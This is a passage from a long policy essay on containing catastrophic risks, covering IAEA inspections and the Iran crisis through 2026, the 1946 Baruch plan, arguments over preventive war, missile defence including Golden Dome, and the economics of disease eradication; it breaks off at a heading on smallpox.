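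South Africa made six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the war in Angola wound down and white minority rule neared its end. It joined the NPT in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme two years later. IAEA inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to check whether its output matched the uranium the government had handed over, and they found no sign that any was missing. Safeguards did not cause South Africa's decision to disarm, but they made it believable, which is useful to a government that wants to reassure its neighbours.

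Iraq was a member in good standing until 1991. Inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year, checked the declared fuel and found it all there. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on undeclared enrichment, partly at the same site. After invading Kuwait in 1990, the government also started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel, hoping to finish between inspections. The Gulf War interrupted that effort, and the scale of what inspectors found afterwards led to the Additional Protocol.

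The failure in North Korea came after detection. In 1992 IAEA chemists analysed samples and found that the country must have separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze its reactor from 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled inspectors, withdrew from the treaty and carried out its first nuclear test in 2006. Governments had fourteen years' warning before the test, but none found a response that both worked and seemed worth the risk of war. UN News (2025) reports that the IAEA still follows North Korea's programme from a distance.

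Meanwhile, centrifuge technology was spreading. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them for Pakistan's bomb. His network later sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. American and British intelligence infiltrated the network, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which then abandoned its programme. The enrichment plants of the 1940s covered many acres and used as much power as a city, but a useful centrifuge plant fits inside a warehouse or a tunnel. Uranium is still a bottleneck, but a much less conspicuous one than when the treaty's inspections were designed.

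### How much of the restraint is due to inspection

Many of the countries Kennedy had in mind were American allies, and alliances may explain their restraint just as well as inspections do. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs but had American protection. South Korea and Taiwan began work towards weapons in the 1970s. Both backed down when the United States threatened to withhold support, but Taiwan started again and stopped for good only in 1988, after one of its senior nuclear scientists defected.

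These causes are hard to separate, because countries that don't want a bomb have little reason to stay out of a treaty against it. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for that in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members of the NPT were less likely to pursue weapons. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions has deterred many countries from starting programmes, although sanctions have seldom stopped one already under way. Both results can be true. Countries can punish a bomb programme only if they know about it, and an inspector's finding achieves little if nobody can act on it, as in North Korea.

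The NPT remains in force, although India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. It had held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Advance.hr's *Kremlj traži hitne nuklearne pregovore* (2026). Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for the time being. The United States preferred to seek a better agreement that would include China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

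Kroenig and Marine (2026) point out in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* that there are no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s, and that China may have 1,500 warheads by 2035. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The lack of limits and negotiations weakens the NPT's central bargain, because the countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspection partly in exchange for disarmament by those that had them.

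### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Iran has had a safeguards agreement since 1974. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, using centrifuges derived from Khan's designs. Sanctions and negotiations followed, and in 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for enrichment, to enrich uranium no further than 3.67%, and to keep no more than about 203 kg of enriched uranium. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let inspectors watch the workshops that made centrifuges. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) put the cost of verifying all this at about €10.4 million a year.

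Supporters claimed that the agreement lengthened Iran's "breakout time", the time needed to make one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium, from two or three months to about a year. The agreement's limits support the one-year figure. The permitted stock contained about 7 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would have had to start largely from natural uranium. Its old centrifuges could together do about 4,300 separative work units a year, a little under one each. A bomb's worth takes about 5,400 units, and the permitted stock would have saved around 900, leaving 4,500, or about a year's work. Inspectors visited often enough to detect an attempt to build a bomb within weeks of its start, which would have left other governments most of a year to respond.

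But the agreement was temporary. The cap on centrifuges was to last ten years, and the caps on enrichment and on the stockpile fifteen. Critics complained that it only postponed the danger and would leave Iran richer and free to enrich as much uranium as it liked. Its defenders expected to use the time to negotiate a longer agreement. Neither expectation was tested, because President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits.

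Iran stayed within the 2015 limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops. Two months later it began enriching uranium to 60%, a level no other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had ever reached. The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, nearly fifty times the 2015 limit, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. Containment had weakened because a political bargain broke down, while the inspectors' methods were still working.

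### The strikes and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, largely because it had failed for years to explain traces of nuclear activity at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. That morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States attacked three of them. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

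On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister negotiated a procedure for new inspections in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution demanding information. In February 2026 Iran wrote that the continuing threat of attack made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

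The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a much longer war. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, through which much of the world's oil travels. In June the two sides signed a memorandum. According to American officials who read the draft to reporters, it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and waived some sanctions (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). Sources disagree about whether the war is over. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) dates its end to the memorandum, while Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) describes a frozen war in which each side blockades the other.

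The only place inspectors got into was Bushehr, the site of Iran's working nuclear power station, which they visited in early June. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the IAEA counts 13 of them as undamaged by the bombing of June 2025, but for months it had no access to any of those except Bushehr. The bombing had therefore ended inspection at undamaged laboratories and research reactors as well as at the plants it hit.

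The situation had not improved by September. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States complained that Iran had given the IAEA no information about any declared plant or material in the past quarter. The agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was. That month the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. The finding of non-compliance required this step, but the board had delayed it for more than a year (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The referral is unlikely to achieve much, because Russia and China can veto Council action and had already voted against a milder resolution in June (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*).

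In his next report, on 13 November, Grossi said the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant and did not know where it was, what condition it was in or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex where Iran also stored much of its most highly enriched uranium. Satellite images show vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance, but cannot show whether they are moving uranium to the plant, clearing rubble or doing something unrelated.

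### What 440.9 kilograms amounts to

Uranium enriched to 60% is 60% uranium-235, so 440.9 kg of it contains

440.9 × 0.60 = 264.5 kg

of the isotope. Divided by 25 kg, that gives 10.6 significant quantities. Enriching the material further would leave some uranium-235 behind in the waste, so about ten is a fair round figure, and it agrees with Grossi's estimate of up to ten bombs. The IAEA had itself verified 432.9 kg of the total and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records.

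All these numbers are for 13 June 2025. According to the report that Grossi issued on 1 September, the IAEA cannot establish how large the uranium stockpile is now, what form it is in or where it is (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). The agency and Western governments believe that most of it survived the bombing (Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*). Inspectors are supposed to check this kind of material every month, but they have not seen it for nearly eighteen months.

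How much this matters depends on what centrifuges Iran has left. Turning 60% material into one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium takes about 60 separative work units. A set of 170 advanced centrifuges could do that in about a month, but would need more than six years if it started from natural uranium. A hall big enough for them is easy to hide. Nobody outside Iran knows whether such a set exists, because the IAEA has been unable to count Iran's centrifuges since it lost access to the workshops in February 2021, more than four years before the bombing began. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon, which could take months or longer, and it denies any intention of doing so.

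### Weighing the strikes

The plants that Iran used to enrich uranium no longer work. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) summarizes an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, a specialist research group in Washington. The assessment concluded that the June 2025 strikes had destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed at the three known sites, and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium there. The strikes also badly damaged Iran's ability to make new centrifuges and the uranium gas they run on. Iranian officials have also said that the damage stopped enrichment (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

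Defenders of the bombing can also argue that inspection had already lost its purpose. With thousands of centrifuges running and a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, Iran could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for its first bomb in days. Inspectors checking monthly might have reported the diversion only after it was complete. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran would have needed far longer to produce that much than inspectors needed to detect the attempt. By 2025 that margin was gone, and no new agreement was in sight. On this view, the strikes traded knowledge that nobody could have used in time for a delay, which American officials estimated in 2025 at between a few months and two years. The second round of attacks presumably lengthened that delay.

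Opponents reply that the strikes hit the part of the programme that inspectors could see. The most dangerous thing Iran had was its stock of uranium, which fits in a few dozen containers and is harder to target than a concrete hall. Before June 2025 the IAEA knew how large that stock was. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), whose damage figures supporters of the bombing rely on, described the loss of monitoring as "near-total" in its assessment of the agency's June 2026 reports. A visit to the new Isfahan plant, which could have revealed where Iran's fourth enrichment site was, had been planned for the day the bombing began.

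The IAEA's findings hardly changed between February and June 2026, according to the Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. A widely reported argument concludes from this that the second war achieved nothing, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. Inspectors couldn't enter the bombed sites before or after the war, so their findings would have looked much the same whatever the bombs had done. The fact that no Iranian bomb has appeared is similarly limited evidence that the strikes worked, because one would expect the same if Iran had never decided to build one.

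The more serious objection is that bombing discourages governments from cooperating with inspectors. Safeguards require a government to tell inspectors where its nuclear plants are, and a government that expects an attack will see that as handing over a list of targets. Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat, though it reaffirmed its commitment to resume inspections once conditions allowed (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). This may be an excuse, since Iran had been restricting inspectors for years before anyone bombed it. But other governments can still conclude that inspections would expose them to attack, and they can see that nobody has bombed North Korea since it built its weapons.

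Earlier strikes on reactors had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concluded from Iraqi sources that the attack turned a vague interest in weapons into a determined secret programme, which inspectors missed until 1991. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and as far as anyone knows Syria never rebuilt it. Syria had few nuclear experts and soon fell into civil war. Iran has many trained engineers and decades of experience with centrifuges, which makes Iraq the closer comparison, although Iraq in 1981 had no stockpile like Iran's and faced much less foreign surveillance.

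Some invented numbers illustrate how the two effects trade off. Suppose that without the strikes Iran had a 5% chance a year of building a bomb, which adds up to a 39% chance over ten years. Suppose the strikes cut the hazard rate to 1% for two years. If it then returns to 5%, the ten-year chance is 34%, and the strikes have helped. If secrecy and fear of another attack push it to 8% instead, the chance is 48%, and the strikes have done harm. The break-even point is a later hazard rate of 6%, so a small but lasting increase in the risk is enough to cancel the benefit of the two safer years over a decade.

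The sum leaves out the harm done by the wars themselves. A strike that hits the wrong place near a reactor can cause a nuclear accident, which is a clear example of a one-time risk of the fix. During the war of 2026, an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. In June, Grossi told the IAEA board that a drone strike on 17 May had damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, and that the station had needed its backup diesel generators (IAEA 2026). Neither incident caused a noticeable release of radiation, but near misses like these are weak evidence of how the next one would go.

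Asked on 4 November about the costs of bombing, Trump said he would "do it again because long term, it's the only answer", the Arms Control Association reports. Eight days later he said the United States did not need a deal with Iran. But if American and Israeli aircraft have to return whenever Iran rebuilds, the strikes are a form of containment, one that costs more each year than inspection and depends more on secret intelligence to find targets. Even destroying every plant would have left the uranium, which Iran refuses to send abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

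Inspectors could return at short notice. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments told the board in November that no technical reason prevented it. Inspectors would then have to find the containers, weigh them and compare the total with the estimate for 13 June 2025. If everything were there, the agency could put on new seals and would regain much of the knowledge it had lost. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, because the missing uranium might be under rubble or in an undeclared tunnel. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, less than a tenth of the stock, is enough for a bomb.

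## Three plans to end the nuclear danger: world ownership, preventive war and missile defence

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country own enrichment plants as long as it declares them, so inspectors in Iran had to judge what the government meant to do with its centrifuges. Under American officials' 1946 plan, building such a plant would itself have been a violation. Others at the time wanted to end the nuclear danger by war while the United States was still the only country with the bomb. Later, Presidents Reagan and Trump hoped to end it with missile defence.

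### An international owner for dangerous plants

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, which asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the government's power dams in Tennessee, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. Their findings appeared in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. According to the report, the consultants first tried to design a good inspection system, but concluded unanimously that none would work if governments went on owning the atomic plants.

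Most of the steps towards a bomb are also steps towards a power station. The consultants reckoned that guarding a single enrichment plant of the wartime type would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check up on people as well as meters. Able scientists would not want such dreary work. Without them, the inspectors would fall behind the people they were watching and could not search intelligently for kinds of factory they had never heard of. Above all, each government would suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

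The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It would also research atomic explosives, so that nobody could get ahead of it. Governments and companies would keep the safer work, such as medical tracers, small research reactors and power stations running on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would mix with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. Any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be a violation, so inspectors would no longer have to judge what its owner planned to do with the ore. The consultants thought a secret programme would need too many illegal steps, from the mine to the bomb, for anyone to hide them all.

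Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these proposals, reports that other scientists attacked the idea soon after the plan became public. Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 makes it useless for a bomb, but centrifuges later made the dilution far easier to undo. Denaturing works even less well for plutonium, because even the mixture of isotopes from an ordinary power reactor can be used in a bomb.

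The consultants thought harder about what would happen if the authority collapsed. The authority could not defend its plants against the country they stood in, so the consultants proposed to spread the plants among nations in a "strategic balance". If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, so that no country would be the only one without a bomb. But the plan would also have put bomb-making plants in countries that had none, and a government that expected its neighbours to seize theirs would have had a strong reason to seize its own quickly. The plan's one-time risk was that a single political crisis might produce several nuclear powers at once.

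### Who gives up what first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch opened on 14 June 1946 by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He had changed the plan so that private industry would do much of the mining, under the authority's supervision, and anyone who held a bomb illegally, seized a plant or obstructed the authority would face swift and certain punishment. He insisted that none of the five great powers could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

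Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, though it hardly mattered. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the only real penalty for a great power that broke the agreement would be war, and countries can go to war without a vote.

The order of the steps mattered far more. Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs once adequate controls were working, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy*. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons, require every existing bomb to be destroyed within three months, and leave each country to punish its own violators. Each side was asking the other to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium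 deposits and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch's opening survey would make it reveal both. The survey would also have identified targets for American bombers.

Gromyko agreed with the Americans that inspection was not enough. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a closed meeting in July that no inspection could guarantee peace and that only cooperation between nations could. The consultants also thought inspection was not enough, but they had concluded that nations would not cooperate, so someone other than nations had to own the plants.

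The commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *New York Herald Tribune*, 1946). The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto still applied, and got no further. Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would not have saved it. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

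### Were the consultants wrong about inspection?

The IAEA's record appears to refute the consultants' view that inspection would fail if governments owned the plants. Governments have owned reactors and enrichment plants under inspection for more than half a century, yet only North Korea has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built a weapon. The agency covers the whole world with a few hundred inspectors, roughly the number the consultants wanted for one plant. The consultants did not foresee how much inspectors could do with seals, cameras and dust analysis, and they underestimated how many scientists would be willing to do the rest of the work.

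But they were trying to solve a harder problem. They wanted a system strong enough for the United States and the Soviet Union to rely on after giving up their bombs, which the treaty did not require them to do. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) notes that arms control generally fails when it limits the power of the powerful. The treaty let five countries keep their weapons, which gave them an interest in stopping everyone else from getting any. Nobody has yet tested whether inspection could secure a world without the bomb, where a hidden stock of ten weapons would matter much more than it would now.

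The consultants' argument has held up best for uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. A government with a working enrichment plant can obey every rule until a few weeks before it has the material for a bomb, and Iran openly got close to that position. Under the 1946 plan, other countries would have been warned when a government installed its first centrifuge, though they would still have had to decide how to respond.

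### War while the monopoly lasted

One plan was preventive war. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the threat of war to impose international control. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), he advised pressing the Soviet Union to join an international government even at the risk of war. He was fairly sure that it would give in, but his plan meant taking a one-time risk that Stalin would refuse. According to an obituary in *Life*, the mathematician John von Neumann said that if people proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

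The reasoning was much the same in each case. The Soviet Union was hostile and would soon have the bomb. A war between two nuclear powers would follow sooner or later, and it would be far worse than a war fought before the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test of August 1949, even though the test had ended the American nuclear monopoly. In a public speech in August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. The White House disowned the speech, and the next year Truman sent Matthews to Dublin as ambassador. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could break up Russia's atomic "nests" in a week if ordered to.

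Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. His officials also had practical objections. NSC 68, their policy paper of April 1950, argued that bombing would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and that the Red Army could respond by overrunning western Europe. In 1949, a committee led by Hubert Harmon, an air force general, had studied the existing war plan. It found that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by themselves bring down the Soviet government or stop its army.

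Eisenhower came closer to accepting the argument for preventive war. In September 1953, shortly after the first Soviet test of a thermonuclear device, he wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. In the summer of 1954 he asked his officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. By August he was telling reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed such a war.

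The comparison between a yearly hazard and a one-time risk can be applied to the advocates' premises, except that the harm from a preventive war was certain, because the fix was itself a war. Suppose a preventive war would have killed 10 million people, counting the fighting in Europe, and a later war between two nuclear powers would have killed 100 million. If the chance of the later war was 5% a year, the chance over twenty years was 63%, or 63 million expected deaths, and attacking looks much better. It still looks better at a hazard of 1% a year, which gives an 18% chance and 18 million expected deaths. The break-even hazard is about 0.5% a year.

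The absence of nuclear war in the decades that followed does not by itself show that the advocates of preventive war were wrong. With an annual risk of 5%, the chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1949 until the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 was 12%; with an annual risk of 1%, it was 66%. The record is good evidence against the higher figure, but either risk would have justified the attack.

The case fails because of a different assumption, that one war would have ended the danger. If the bombing had set the Soviet programme back by five years and left the government in place, the twenty-year chance of a later war would have dropped from 63% to 53%. That would have prevented about 10 million expected deaths, no more than the attack itself would have caused. If the attack had also made the Soviet Union more determined, and raised the later risk of war from 5% to 6% a year, it would have prevented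 only about 4 million. To make the fix decisive, the United States would have had to occupy the largest country in the world. Under Groves's rule, it would then have had to attack each new country that tried to build the bomb. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered striking China's nuclear plants, but decided against it.

Kneese's objection to adding up costs and benefits that fall on different people also applies here. Soviet citizens and western Europeans would have suffered most of the certain deaths, while much of the benefit would have gone to Americans not yet born.

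### A shield against missiles

The consultants of 1946 assumed that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons, though they allowed that one might be possible in the remote future. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to intercept ballistic missiles and so render nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, soon nicknamed Star Wars, had spent roughly $30 billion without deploying anything by the time the Clinton administration ended it in 1993.

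A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a defence can attack it at three stages. During the boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning, the missile is bright, slow and fragile, and it has not yet released its warheads. But an interceptor has to be close by to hit it in that time, which for launch sites deep inside Russia or China means in orbit. Satellites in low orbits circle the Earth every hour and a half, so at any moment almost all of them are too far from a given launch site to intercept a missile.

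The midcourse phase is the longest, about twenty minutes of coasting through space. This gives the defence time but also lets the attacker use cheap decoys. With no air to slow it, a light balloon travels exactly as a heavy warhead does, so the attacker can release dozens of balloons and put the warhead inside one of them. The defence must either identify the balloon that holds the warhead or shoot at them all. In the terminal phase the air strips away the balloons, but only a minute or so remains, and an interceptor can protect only a small area around itself. Covering every American city would take a great many interceptor batteries.

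In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set out three conditions a defence had to meet before it was worth deploying. It had to be effective, and it had to be survivable, because otherwise an enemy would destroy it first. It also had to be cheaper at the margin, meaning that stopping one more missile should cost less than building one more. Otherwise the attacker could always restore his advantage by adding missiles. Reagan adopted the test as policy, and it is still the best one available.

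The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that attack warheads in midcourse. They have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests since 1999. The usual remedy is to fire several at each warhead. If their failures were independent, four interceptors that each hit 55% of the time would together stop a warhead 96% of the time. At four shots each, the 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads, with about a 63% chance of stopping all of them. But a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the other three, a common-cause failure.

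The tests also took place under favourable conditions. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades, and that no system has yet been shown to be able to stop even one long-range missile or warhead in the conditions of a real nuclear attack. Israel's defences have stopped most of the ballistic missiles that Iran has fired at it, but those carried ordinary explosives, and a city can survive if one in ten of them gets through.

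### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new shield, later named Golden Dome, to protect the United States from every kind of missile attack by any adversary. He expected it to cost $175 billion and to be fully working before his term ends in January 2029 (Michigan Public, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now estimates the cost at $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to do what the order describes would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

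Guetlein's price covers half as many years as the other figure and evidently a smaller system. He says outside analysts do not understand his design, but the Pentagon refused to brief the budget office on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

The budget office's model provides the figures needed to apply Nitze's test. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the model includes 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could together engage only ten targets at once. Without them the system would cost about $448 billion, according to ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*. The orbital layer therefore costs about $743 billion, or $74 billion for each missile it can engage at once. If another missile and its silo cost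 an attacker $200 million, the defence costs about 370 times as much as the offence.

This is an average, and the layer could handle more missiles if they came one after another. But an attacker chooses the timing, and doubling the number of missiles launched together would require roughly twice as many satellites. The figures may also understate how many interceptors are needed. The budget office allows about 780 for each missile, whereas the American Physical Society has suggested at least 1,600 for a fast-burning solid-fuel one, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*. Orbital interceptors are also vulnerable, because they follow predictable paths and an enemy could clear a gap before attacking. Low satellites fall out of orbit within a few years and have to be replaced, so even a shield that worked would be a form of containment that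 costs a great deal every year.

The programme has since narrowed its aims. Guetlein said in September 2026 that the first stage, due in 2028, would mostly connect existing systems and would defend against a limited strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". The full system is due by 2035. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for the orbital interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. The first large trials of the whole system checked its software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

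Funding is less certain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the programme has committed all of it. For the next year the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a one-off bill and only $398 million in the regular budget. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators called this a threat to the programme and offered $9.4 billion more in regular funds instead. Guetlein had warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome without a funding decision.

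### How a defence can add to the danger

A rival that fears a shield can build more missiles, as Nitze's test assumes, or better ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences for this reason. In the 1970s Britain spent about £1 billion on decoys and other changes to get its submarine missiles past the interceptors around Moscow. After the United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002, Russia developed a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, neither of which travels on the path that American interceptors cover. President Putin presented them in 2018 as his answer to American defences.

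More worryingly, a missile shield could encourage a first strike in a crisis, because it is more useful against a weakened rival than against a full attack. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one has a shield that can stop 100. If its rival launches everything, 900 warheads get through. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of its rival's warheads, only 100 are left to retaliate, and the shield can stop them all. The rival can work this out too, so it will be tempted to launch before it loses its missiles. That temptation exists even if the shield works badly, as long as the rival fears it might work well.

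Supporters of a limited defence reply that none of this applies to a system built to stop a few missiles from North Korea, because Russia has far too many warheads to worry about it. Such a system could also stop a missile launched by accident. It would make a small coercive strike harder to plan, since an attacker who could not count on one missile getting through would have to fire many and risk full retaliation. These are good arguments, and they do not depend on a perfect defence.

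Even the small attacks that a limited shield is meant to stop could involve many warheads. Lamb and Grego cite estimates that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 long-range missiles, each with several warheads and good decoys, and that one Russian submarine acting without orders could launch about 100 warheads. Some supporters also want a limited shield to stop "ragged retaliation", meaning an attack with the missiles a rival has left after an American first strike. Russian and Chinese planners fear exactly this use of a shield. A shield that could stop 100 warheads would worry China in particular, because its arsenal, though growing quickly, is still much smaller than Russia's.

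Interceptors on ships or aircraft near North Korea might catch its missiles while their engines were still burning, before they released any decoys, but could not reach missiles launched from deep inside China or Russia. The ships or aircraft would have to stay in position all year and react within a minute or two of a launch, which might still be too slow against fast solid-fuel missiles.

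## Smallpox and polio: what eradication ended and what it left

Even a working missile shield would need new satellites every few years, whereas eradicating a disease should let the spending stop while the benefit continues. People have eradicated one human disease, smallpox, and have been trying to eradicate polio since 1988. Both diseases are natural, but the vaccines, the virus stocks still in laboratory freezers and the ability to remake a virus from its genetic sequence are products of technology.

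### Why ending a disease differs from controlling it

In *Eradication versus control*, a paper for the World Health Organization (WHO), the economist Scott Barrett (2004) defines control as public action that keeps an infection rarer than it would be if people only acted on their own. Eradication means eliminating the disease from every country at once, so its success depends on the place where conditions are worst.

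Unlike control, eradication protects everyone born later and lets countries stop vaccinating. Barrett calls the money this saves a dividend. Suppose controlling a disease costs $1 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, paying that forever is equivalent to paying about $33 billion now, so it would be worth spending up to that much on a campaign certain to succeed, or half as much on one with an even chance.

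Controlling a disease very well without eradicating it can therefore be a poor choice. A world that vaccinates almost everyone bears nearly the full cost of eradication every year but never gets the savings from ending vaccination. Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal disease eradication*, showed with a mathematical model that when eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, and never a high rate held indefinitely.

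The last cases are also the most expensive. Teams have to search the most remote villages and keep vaccinating in neighbouring countries to prevent a handful of infections. Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, was down to 25 reported cases in 2016. Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues (2017) note in *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* that the cost per case was then higher than ever before. A long endgame can cause what *Benchmarking the Cost per Person of Mass Treatment* calls "funder fatigue" and tempt donors to cut back too soon.

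Countries' interests may also diverge near the end of an eradication campaign. Barrett points out that the last infected country might not gain enough from eliminating the disease to pay for it, even if the world would gain a great deal. WHO cannot compel that country to act. But rich countries have a selfish reason to pay, since they cannot safely stop vaccinating until the disease is eliminated there.

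### How smallpox ended

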